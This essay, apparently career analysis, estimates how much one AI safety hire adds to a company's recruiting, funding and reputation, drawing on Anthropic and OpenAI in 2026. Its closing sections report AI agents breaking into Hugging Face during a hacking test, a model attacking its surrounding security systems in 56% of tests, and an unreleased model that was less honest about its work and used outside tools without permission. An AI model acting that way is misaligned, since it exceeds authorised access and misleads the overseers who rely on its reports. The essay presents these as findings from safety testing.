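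- *Military limits.* During the Pentagon dispute OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff that the company would push for the same limits as Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI then signed a deal that Altman admitted had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and worked on additions to it. Schwarzer resigned the day after Altman announced those additions, so his departure can't have caused them. The open letter had urged both companies' leaders to follow Anthropic, which makes pressure from existing staff a better candidate.
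- *Outside evaluators.* In September 2026 Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company, as described by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Later that month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, advocated similar steps across the industry. This practice spread through government.

Rivals also joined Amodei's September call to slow AI development. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported their support two days after Amodei published the call, too soon for rejected job offers to have influenced them much. They also give up much less by supporting a slowdown than by slowing down.

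Recruiting pressure should be most effective at spreading cheap practices. If a company loses n recruits a year because it lacks some practice, and each is worth b more than the person it hires instead, it gains by adopting the practice when n × b exceeds the annual cost. A company that loses five recruits a year, each worth $2 million more than their replacement, would spend up to $10 million a year. That would cover a small research team, which fits Amodei's 2024 example, but not the delay of a product that would earn $100 million. A company can also respond to losing staff without becoming any safer. OpenAI met Meta's offers with bonuses, and that December it stopped making new employees wait for their shares to vest.

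Any such benefit has to be weighed against the work that the recruits do. A candidate tells a rival once why they turned it down, then may spend years making Anthropic's models more capable. Amodei accepts part of this objection, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Axios is less sure that those choices lost money overall, since the Claude app topped the American download charts after the Pentagon dispute.

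Anthropic's filing for its public share sale strengthens the objection. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan, and concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Researchers who join to work on that plan could speed up AI progress considerably. The tradeoff would be worthwhile only if rivals copied practices that substantially reduce risk, and the documented cases don't show recruits causing that.

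### People who changed employer and people new to the field

Recruits add most to the field's capabilities work if they would otherwise have stayed out of it. Of the seven recruits in the table, Schwarzer, Jumper and Nordeen came directly from rival developers of advanced models. Boyd and Mellet came from large technology companies that also sell AI, and Hughes had been building data centres. Karpathy had been running an education start-up, so his pre-training work looks like an addition, though he wanted to be at the frontier and might well have joined another leading company if Anthropic hadn't existed.

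No source gives the split for all of Anthropic's recruits. Even if 1,000 researchers and engineers left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 (another invented number), Zeki's 25% would mean 250 went to Anthropic. That is less than a tenth of the 2,800 people Anthropic added between February and November, though many of the 2,800 work in sales, law or finance. SignalFire names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the payments company Stripe as the main sources of talent for AI companies generally. So a large share of recruits probably come from outside the leading AI developers. It is unclear how many would otherwise have stayed outside, since an engineer who left Stripe for Anthropic may also have had an offer from OpenAI.

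The effect on the whole field also depends on what happens to the posts that people leave or turn down. In the earlier example, a company with a quality bar gained 2.6 extra capabilities researchers a year from a reputation worth 10% of pay. Suppose that 70% of them would otherwise have worked for a rival and 30% would have done something else. If the rivals can't find anyone else good enough, the field gains only the 30%, or about 0.8 researchers. If the rivals fill every gap with people from outside the field, the field gains 2.6, although the replacements will probably be less able. Competition for the best-known researchers suggests that rivals struggle to replace them, which puts the gain nearer 0.8. Junior engineers are easier to replace, so for them the gain is probably closer to 2.6.

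## Judging the effect on investors

AI companies also compete for capital, which pays for the compute their recruits use. People who claim that safety attracts capital can mean two different things. They may mean that some investors want a company to be careful and will accept a lower return to support one. Or they may mean that investors want profits, and that careful companies win more customers. A rough formula for a company's value keeps the two claims apart:

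V = m × R

R is yearly revenue, and m is the price investors pay for each dollar of it. Customers who want safe products raise R. Investors raise m if they care about safety itself or just expect a careful company to avoid lawsuits and disasters. The formula doesn't work for a start-up without revenue, whose investors can judge only the founders and their plans.

### Anthropic's first backers

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part. Both were major donors to AI safety research. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also invested. Anthropic's announcement did not include how much each investor put in.

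The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. FTX reportedly bought $500 million of non-voting shares, which would be 86% of that round and 71% of the first two rounds combined. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

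Tallinn doubts that his money was decisive. He has written that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that Anthropic would have found a similar sum elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He thinks the founders chose backers like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' profit motive to shape their early strategy. He has some interest in believing that his money wasn't decisive, since critics often ask why someone worried about AI invests in it. But several founders had led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, and other groups that left OpenAI did get venture capital.

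It is harder to imagine who else would have funded the 2022 round. Anthropic had around 40 employees and no product, and ChatGPT, which set off the investment boom, was still seven months away. Without Bankman-Fried, the company might have raised much less and trained its first models later. If there was a 30% chance of a one-year delay (an invented figure), his money brought Anthropic's work forward by an expected 3.6 months. So the company would probably have started anyway, but sympathetic backers may well have helped it grow sooner.

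Remmelt Ellen, who argues against taking safety jobs at these companies, thinks founders have repeatedly attracted their first funding and engineers by voicing concerns about safety, then come to depend on large technology companies. But worry about AI doesn't always lead people to invest. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid signalling approval of its plans.

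Some early investors also planned to spend their profits on safety, which is roughly how Tallinn describes his policy. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that a company fund, staff pledges and matching donations could provide $156 billion for philanthropy. If just 1% of that went to technical AI safety, it could pay 600 researchers, about as many as the whole field employed in 2025, $1 million a year each for more than two and a half years. Nobody knows how much will go to safety, but anyone who counts investment in Anthropic as a harm should also count these donations.

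### Cloud companies and public shareholders

Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024. Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion in October 2023. Both companies also sell Anthropic compute. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports agreements worth about $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that cloud companies are in effect financing their own customers. This gives them a good reason to invest whether or not they care about safety.

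Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, which led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026, don't specialise in safety either. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that overlapping groups of sovereign wealth funds and institutions back Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. An investor who holds all three probably isn't choosing among them based on safety.

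Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an IPO. The shares closed that day at $97.17, a price at which the offering would have raised nearly $14 billion more. With that much unmet demand, Anthropic could have lost a small group of safety-minded buyers and still sold every share.

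Some investors may have paid extra for Anthropic's mission. Before trading began, Dario Amodei told the audience that AI would go much better if people were "obsessed with safety". The company is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the sale, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected this status to make some investors pay less. Mowshowitz also found that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic had expected investors to pay more for such sacrifices, it would have had good reason to advertise them.

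The formula gives another rough check. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) calculates that the May round valued Anthropic at 20.5 times its annualized revenue at the time. Published valuations at the November offer price range from $1.35 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to about $68 billion a year, so investors were then paying 20 to 22 times revenue. Thus m hardly moved between May and November, although Jacob Coxon resigned in protest during those months, and revenue growth explains most of the rise in value. Good and bad news about safety could have cancelled out, but these figures give no sign that investors' view of Anthropic's safety was adding much to its value.

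An outside safety rating also seems to have had little effect. The newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development under certain conditions. It raised $30 billion that same month. The falling score didn't stop investors from funding the company, though they might have paid more for one with a better score.

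### What business customers pay for

The claim about customers has better support, though most of that support comes from analysts or people with a stake in Anthropic. Rolfes, who cites no survey of customers, says that Anthropic must keep customers' trust in its accuracy, especially in finance and healthcare, and that safety is central to its brand.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) offers more specific evidence. The company says it worked with more than 100 customers on a system that detects misuse of its models while customers keep control of the stored data. Banks and hospitals evidently want that control, partly because of a safety measure. Detecting sophisticated misuse requires records of what users do, and many businesses don't want an outside company to keep them. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use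 its Fable 5 and 5.1 models without retaining their data, which presumably left it with less to search for signs of misuse. Mowshowitz lists the data problem among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

Most customers seem to come for what the models can do. The Next Web attributes Anthropic's growth to demand for Claude's coding ability and, more recently, for a model that finds security flaws. Huxiu reports that usage-based fees made up 83% of revenue in 2025 and that net revenue retention was about 900%, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A safety reputation may help win a first contract with a cautious customer, such as a bank, but it can't easily explain so large an increase in usage afterward.

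Safety can greatly affect revenue when it determines whether a product can be sold at all. In mid-2026, US officials imposed export controls on one of Anthropic's most powerful models. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported that the company had dismissed White House concerns that users could get around the guardrails on Fable 5. The worry for investors was that "the government can shut it down", as Roytburg (2026) put it in the headline of *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*.

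If a blocked model would have brought in a tenth of the $47 billion in yearly sales that Anthropic reported in May, each week off the market would cost about $90 million. A safety hire who got the model back on sale a week earlier would save that amount. Few hires will ever be in that position, and the benefit comes from stronger guardrails or a persuasive test, not from a general reputation for caring about safety.

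### Safety positions that cost money

Anthropic's views on safety can also deter investors. In its IPO filing, the company warns that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Possible consequences include investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble getting visas for staff. Anthropic expects to continue its political advocacy anyway.

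Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled it a supply-chain risk, has had a more direct effect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic says in the filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases whatever the courts decide. It has also said that billions of dollars in revenue are at stake. If it lost $3 billion a year and investors still paid 20.5 times revenue, its value would fall by about $60 billion, or 6% of the May valuation.

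These warnings don't show how likely such losses are. Companies routinely tell investors that policy changes could hurt them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out, partly because they can be sued for omitting a risk. The label also didn't stop Anthropic from raising money, and its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May while the dispute continued. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that the military ban might repel some investors and attract others, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

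Safety researchers have little to do with most of this, but anyone who attributes some of the goodwill from a company's public stance to safety hires should also attribute some of the backlash to them.

### What other companies raised

Companies with weaker safety reputations have raised comparable sums, which suggests that investors don't pay much for safety as such. OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and raised $122 billion the next month, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). SpaceX raised $75 billion from the public in June, although Olson found only two or three safety staff at xAI.

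Safe Superintelligence is an exception. Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, co-founded it in June 2024 solely to build a safe superintelligence, with no plans to sell anything before then. It raised $1 billion within three months and reportedly another $2 billion by April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. The company had no revenue, so investors were paying for the mission, for Sutskever or for both. Thinking Machines Lab, whose founders also came from OpenAI but emphasized safety less, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had released a product. This suggests that famous founders can attract most of the money without a safety mission.

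| Company | When | Raised | What it sold at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2021 | $124 million | Nothing |
| Anthropic | April 2022 | $580 million | Nothing |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 to 2025 | About $3 billion | Nothing |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | About $2 billion | Nothing |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | ChatGPT and its other models |
| SpaceX | June 2026 | $75 billion | Rocket launches, satellite internet and AI |
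| Anthropic | November 2026 | $81 billion | Claude |

The sums depend heavily on the date, since investors were far more eager to invest in AI in 2026 than in 2021. SpaceX also had a large business outside AI. A fairer test would compare companies with similar revenue, growth and timing, but there are too few leading developers to do that well.

### What share prices could reveal

Economists often measure how investors respond to news with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then look for an unusual move on the day of the news. If r is the share's return that day and r_m is the market's, the unusual part is

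r − (a + b × r_m)

where a and b come from earlier trading. For example, if a is zero and b is 1.5, a share that falls 4% on a day when the market falls 2% has an unusual return of −1%.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly 8% of its value, or about $100 billion, on 8 February 2023, after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. Investors may have been reacting to the mistake, but they may have been more worried about competition from Microsoft, which had announced an AI-powered version of its Bing search engine the day before. Mowshowitz estimates that forecasts of Anthropic's value on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, fell by about 4% in response to its third-quarter sales figures. A useful study would have to find out whether safety news moves prices nearly as much.

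Judging the effect on investors will take time at Anthropic, whose shares have traded only since 19 November. If their daily returns typically differ from expected returns by 3%, an analyst would need about 35 similar safety announcements to detect an average effect of 1%. A 1% effect would be worth about $17 billion, and a single hire is unlikely to matter that much. A hire who added $10 million to Anthropic's value would move the share price by less than a thousandth of 1%.

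### Choosing a number

A reader needs an estimate of how much less money the company would raise if it lost its safety reputation. Let q be the share of its funding that comes from investors who would leave, and f the fraction of that money the company could replace from others. The loss, as a share of all the money raised, is

q × (1 − f)

Suppose a start-up raises $124 million, as Anthropic did in 2021, and 60% comes from backers who insist on safety. If those backers left and the company could replace 70% of their money, it would lose 18% of its funding, or about $22 million. A company selling $81 billion of shares would lose 0.1%, or $81 million, if buyers of 2% of the shares left and others replaced 95% of their money.

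All four inputs are guesses, but the contrast probably holds. The large company loses more money but would barely notice, because it already has customers and cash, whereas the start-up might have to delay training a model. A single hire also matters much more to the start-up's reputation, particularly if a sympathetic backer knows the person. For a young company that depends on a few such backers, a loss of 5% to 30% seems a sensible range. For a company like Anthropic today, zero is a reasonable starting point, and the range should include small negative numbers to allow for political backlash.

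Some of the money would otherwise have gone to a rival developer, which reduces the effect on the whole field. The reduction is greater for the large company, whose shareholders can easily buy SpaceX shares instead, than for a start-up whose backers might have given the money to charity.

An estimate should list extra revenue from customers separately from a higher valuation, because the valuation already reflects the profits that investors expect from that revenue. How much revenue a safety researcher brings in depends on the job. Someone who makes Claude harder to misuse or more reliable in a hospital could help even the largest AI company win contracts. Research on how future models might deceive their developers probably won't bring in any customers for years.

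## Finding one hire's share of a company's safety reputation

In the earlier hiring example, a reputation worth 10% of pay brought a company 2.6 extra capabilities researchers a year. If the company employs 200 safety researchers, a candidate for its safety team needs to know the marginal effect, which is how many more recruits the company would get with 201 safety researchers than with 200. Dividing 2.6 by 200 gives the average effect, 0.013 recruits a year per safety researcher.

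### What the reputation is made of

Much of a safety reputation comes from things a new researcher can't change, such as founders' statements, published policies and legal structure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that hours before Anthropic's shares began trading, its president, Daniela Amodei, told an audience at the Nasdaq that a "safety-first" culture set the company apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with bold stands, a unique governance structure and a relatively strong, though still inadequate, safety culture.

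Decisions that require a company to make sacrifices probably add more to its safety reputation than statements do. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in about August 2026, writes that the company let in outside evaluators, delayed its next big training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Its leaders made all those decisions. A hire mostly adds to the reputation by writing papers or being well known.

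Suppose that the founders, policies and legal structure bring in 1.6 of the 2.6 recruits and the safety team brings in the other 1.0. Suppose also that each new safety researcher adds less than the one before, so that a team of n people brings in

1.1 × n/(n + 20)

recruits a year. The numbers and the shape of the curve are invented, but outsiders who have heard of 50 safety researchers at a company will hardly notice another.

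| Safety researcher | Extra capabilities recruits a year |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.052 |
| 11th | 0.024 |
| 51st | 0.0044 |
| 201st | 0.00045 |

The 201st researcher brings in about one recruit every 2,200 years. That is a twenty-ninth of the average effect.

Even the split between 1.6 and 1.0 is artificial. If the company dismissed its whole safety team, few people would still believe the founders, and it might lose nearly all 2.6 recruits. If the founders announced that they no longer worried about AI, the team's papers might not save the reputation either. The team and the founders could each get almost all the credit, and their shares would add up to far more than 100%. Estimating what one more researcher adds avoids this problem because everything else stays the same.

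### Cheaper ways to buy goodwill

Leo Gao, who also argued that safety teams can bargain for compute, doubts that companies get much goodwill from research on extinction risk. Commenting on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, he wrote that for the audiences that matter, other gestures are "way cheaper per unit of goodwill". Extinction risk seems weird to anyone who doesn't already take it seriously. He thinks safetywashing should be a bigger worry for people who work on more ordinary kinds of safety, or on sharing AI's benefits, than for alignment researchers.

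Another reader replied that the people who do take extinction risk seriously include good machine-learning researchers whom the companies want to hire. The reader meant the circle around LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk began. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, which supports the reader's point. The concern has also spread well beyond LessWrong. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

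Gao and the reader have different audiences in mind, and the cost of goodwill depends on the audience. Suppose a company spends $1 million on protections for teenagers that please 100,000 customers, and $10 million on extinction research that wins over two candidates. The protections cost $10 per customer pleased, and the research costs $5 million per candidate, but the protections may not win over any candidates. Most recruits are worth less than $5 million to a company, though Meta has offered a few researchers far more. So a company would rarely fund extinction research just to recruit people, but research it funds for other reasons could still attract some recruits.

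A company can also appeal more cheaply to people who worry about extinction by talking about it. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues that such warnings cost Anthropic almost nothing and helped it stand out from competitors. If the warnings earned most of the goodwill, Gao is right that the research wasn't needed for that purpose. But candidates who know the field would probably stop believing the warnings if the company had no serious research behind them. That is a reason to keep a credible safety team, but it is little help in deciding whether the team needs a 201st member.

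### Which research impresses whom

The most detailed look at these incentives is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a literature review by Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024). They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into research areas, then judged how much reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the product would encourage a company to work on each area.

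| Research area | Share of papers | Likely effect on reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 39% | Fewer offensive replies; little benefit yet from the more speculative methods |
| Interpretability | 24% | Weak with customers, but helps with hiring |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 13% | Avoids embarrassing failures |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Lets a company claim credibly that a model is safe, but a failed test can hurt |
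| Power-seeking by AI systems | 4% | Small, because most of the danger lies in the future |
| Honesty | 4% | Makes the company look trustworthy |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current training methods) | 3% | Small, because the work is speculative |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 3% | Avoids damaging leaks, such as personal data |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave) | 1% | Small, and could backfire by alarming people |

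Only six of the 80 papers fall in the three areas where Delaney and colleagues expect little benefit to reputation. This could be because companies favour research that makes them look good, or because the same three areas also do little to improve products. Interpretability could be an exception. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that this focus may reflect the company's values and history more than general corporate incentives.

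The ratings are the reviewers' judgments, and no one has tested them on customers or job candidates. They also lean toward what customers and journalists notice. The reviewers specifically mention hiring for only one area in the table, interpretability, because they think technical people can recognise impressive work. The same people might be just as impressed by a striking demonstration of a deceptive model, even if it alarmed everyone else. For a candidate who worries about strengthening the company, research on power-seeking is probably safer than interpretability, but the difference in reputation is too small and uncertain to be the basis for choosing a problem to work on.

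### Two capabilities researchers who came for safety

Public resignations give some evidence about the effect of a single hire. If hiring one more safety researcher makes a company look more responsible, someone quitting over safety should make it look less responsible and attract far more publicity.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation made news around the world in September 2026, worked on pre-training rather than safety research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. State of AI reports that he joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, which makes him almost exactly the kind of recruit that critics of safety hiring worry about. He stayed for four months. Axios reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had little to gain from flattering or attacking the company. He also left the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI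 labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Coxon's complaint was mostly about the race between companies. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to result in corners being cut. Stanciuc points out that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but never fake. Coxon also wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks and raced anyway. A researcher choosing between the two companies could have read his posts and still preferred Anthropic.

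Zarkesh's letter is better evidence about recruiting, because it gives the reason for joining in the recruit's own words. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research on models that operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic selects for altruistic employees and leaders, and that this belief was "much of what motivated me to join". Dario Amodei heard similar reasons from people who had just accepted jobs with him, whereas Zarkesh gave this one after leaving, and in the same letter doubts whether the world is better off because Anthropic exists.

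The two cases show that a safety reputation can attract people who do capabilities work, but not that safety hires were responsible. Zarkesh mentions colleagues' altruism and Amodei's sincerity, and neither case includes any mention of a specific safety researcher or paper.

The letter also describes how a safety reputation can affect people after they join. If staff think their company is more responsible than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise becomes easier to justify. Zarkesh adds that people who see themselves as altruists are very uncomfortable considering that their work does harm. Having safety researchers as colleagues might make it easier for capabilities researchers to stay. This effect could matter more than recruiting at a company with thousands of staff, but one extra safety researcher would again add very little to it.

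### Whether hiring changed afterwards

There is no public sign that the departures slowed Anthropic's hiring. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report one change in the company's recruitment, a smaller share of junior technical posts, and link it to the spread of AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) cites an investor's estimate that the median employee had worked at Anthropic for about nine months by November. That fits very fast hiring over the year, but doesn't show whether hiring slowed after September.

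Anthropic added 2,800 people between February and November, or roughly 310 a month. Chance alone would typically move the monthly total by about 18, so nobody could detect a loss of three recruits a month from headcounts. Those three might be the researchers who care most about safety. It would be better to compare the share of capabilities researchers who turned down offers before and after the resignation. Anthropic could calculate those figures but hasn't published them.

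Even so, no new safety researcher gets nearly as much attention as Coxon's posts did. If that much publicity didn't visibly change hiring, the arrival of an ordinary safety researcher should change it much less.

Safety hires can also resign publicly. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026, wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that the resignation letter spread much further than expected. Others criticise the company's position without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Some candidates will find such statements frightening, while others may want to work at a company that lets its staff make them.

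The risk of a public resignation could cancel the reputational benefit of a typical safety hire. In the example, the 201st researcher brings in about 0.0014 recruits over three years. If one safety hire in 200 resigns in public, the expected loss equals this gain when each such resignation loses the company 0.27 recruits, about a tenth of the number it gains from its reputation each year. Nobody knows how many recruits a company actually loses after a public resignation, so the effect of an ordinary hire on reputation could be slightly negative.

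### Anthropic's split with the safety movement

The people most likely to join a company for its safety work are also the most likely to notice when they disagree with it. Nolan reports that some prominent figures in AI safety broke openly with Anthropic before it went public. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, stood outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers Adler knows consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic answered that it still aims to show that a careful company can succeed commercially.

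The disagreement is about how Anthropic uses its position. Zarkesh objects that Anthropic pushed the frontier forward and that its distrust of OpenAI and China has made cooperation harder. Mowshowitz criticises a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic that would have overridden so much state law that passing it might have been no better than passing nothing. He also says that Anthropic looks great to informed people who think its methods can solve the problem, and far short of what is needed to those who think the problem goes well beyond those methods.

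Hiring more safety researchers can't do much to win back the second group. Someone who wants a ban on recursive self-improvement won't change their mind because Anthropic published another interpretability paper. So the split probably lowers an ordinary hire's marginal effect on the candidates who used to value safety research most. Anthropic also depends less on those candidates than it did in 2021, now that it has more than 5,000 employees.

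A respected critic who joins could have the opposite effect, because people who distrust the company learn something from the decision. Carlsmith published a long explanation of his move to Anthropic. He let its communications staff see the post beforehand but spoke only for himself. An endorsement from someone with his doubts may impress other doubters more than years of unsigned work. The company could also suffer more harm if he later left and explained why.

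### Setting the number

A reader can set this input by multiplying the hire's estimated share of the company's whole reputation by the company-wide effect. For a company like the one in the example, these are reasonable starting points, but they are judgments because nobody has measured any of them.

| Kind of safety hire | Share of reputation | Extra capabilities recruits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any level, unknown outside, work stays internal | 0 | 0 |
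| Junior or mid-level, publishes as part of a team | 0.02% | 0.0005 |
| Senior, leads published work that the field knows | 0.2% | 0.005 |
| Famous enough that joining makes news | Up to 2% | Up to 0.05 |

The second row comes from the 201st researcher. The last row is based on the assumption that the ten best-known people account for half of the safety team's contribution, or 0.05 recruits each. The third row is a guess between those two.

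Several adjustments follow from the job:

- If the next candidate would fill the post, use only the difference between the two people's shares, which is usually zero for a junior post.
- At a company with ten safety researchers instead of 200, multiply the second row by about 50. Such a company may also receive fewer applications, so the recruiting effect it multiplies should be smaller too.
- Raise the figure for interpretability and other work that technical people admire. Lower it for work that few outsiders will notice.
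- Internal work that prevents a public failure does protect the company's reputation. Count that benefit with the customers it keeps, and leave the recruiting figure at zero.
- Let the range run below zero for anyone who might resign in public. Fame before joining is a poor guide to this risk, since few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon before he quit.

For most hires, publication affects the company's reputation more than seniority does, because outsiders can't give a company credit for research they never see. A candidate can ask how often the team publishes, whose names go on the papers and whether staff may speak for themselves. But someone who keeps good research secret to avoid helping the company's image would also keep it from safety teams elsewhere, and judging by the table, the benefit to the company's image is rarely large enough to justify that.

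## Estimating the direct value of the research

An ordinary safety hire has little effect on a company's budget, recruiting or investors, so the value of the job depends mostly on the research. A rough formula for its direct value is

(q − p × r) × (1 − s − c)

where q is the hire's yearly output, counted in years of work by a typical safety researcher. The next candidate would produce r, and p is the chance that this person would otherwise have filled the post. The research may also make models more able or easier to sell, which cancels a share s of the benefit. And the company may respond to safer models by taking more risk, which cancels a share c. If s and c add up to more than 1, the research does net harm.

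### Access to unreleased models

In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. Researchers outside the company can't study that second model.

OpenAI's staff turned the break-in into a new test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that they gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release, never did. Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal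 coding tasks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running lines of alignment research, from changes in pre-training to more careful grading during reinforcement learning. It released the model on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), so customers benefited from that research by the end of the same summer. But the score of zero offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about.

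Insiders can also work on the danger a model poses before its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal use as a separate stage, in which the company tests a model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so safeguards that apply only to customers would have come too late. A few outsiders now have some of the same access, including the evaluators Anthropic let in that September, but most safety researchers at universities and nonprofits don't.

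### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model so far and emphasised that it stayed within its authorised tasks. On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing it, the company confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. The new model wrote better than its predecessors and was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

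This is the clearest recent case of safety research changing a release decision, and Zeff calls such decisions rare. It also shows that alignment methods may not last, since whatever made GPT-6 Astra respect its limits worked less well in the next version. A method is worth much less if researchers have to fix the same problem again after every training run.

The size of the benefit is harder to judge. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a better model. The company had said it would focus on making future models safer, and it expected them to be more capable than the one it cancelled. The research therefore spared customers a less honest model and gave OpenAI time to work on the problem, but it did not stop the company from building more powerful systems.

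The circumstances were also unusual. Beaumont noted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. Its executives were about to meet President Trump. The same test results might have had less effect at another time.

### One researcher's share

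A researcher's share of a result like this is how much less likely it would have been without them. Suppose a team of 20 would catch such a fault 90% of the time, and a team of 19 would catch it 89.5% of the time. If the company's leaders act on 60% of these findings, the twentieth researcher raises the chance of a cancelled release by 0.3 percentage points. Now suppose one researcher invented a test that nobody else would have thought of, and it raised the chance of catching the fault from 60% to 90%. That researcher raised the chance of cancellation by 18 points. Dividing the credit equally would give everyone 5%, which is far too much for most of the team and too little for the inventor.

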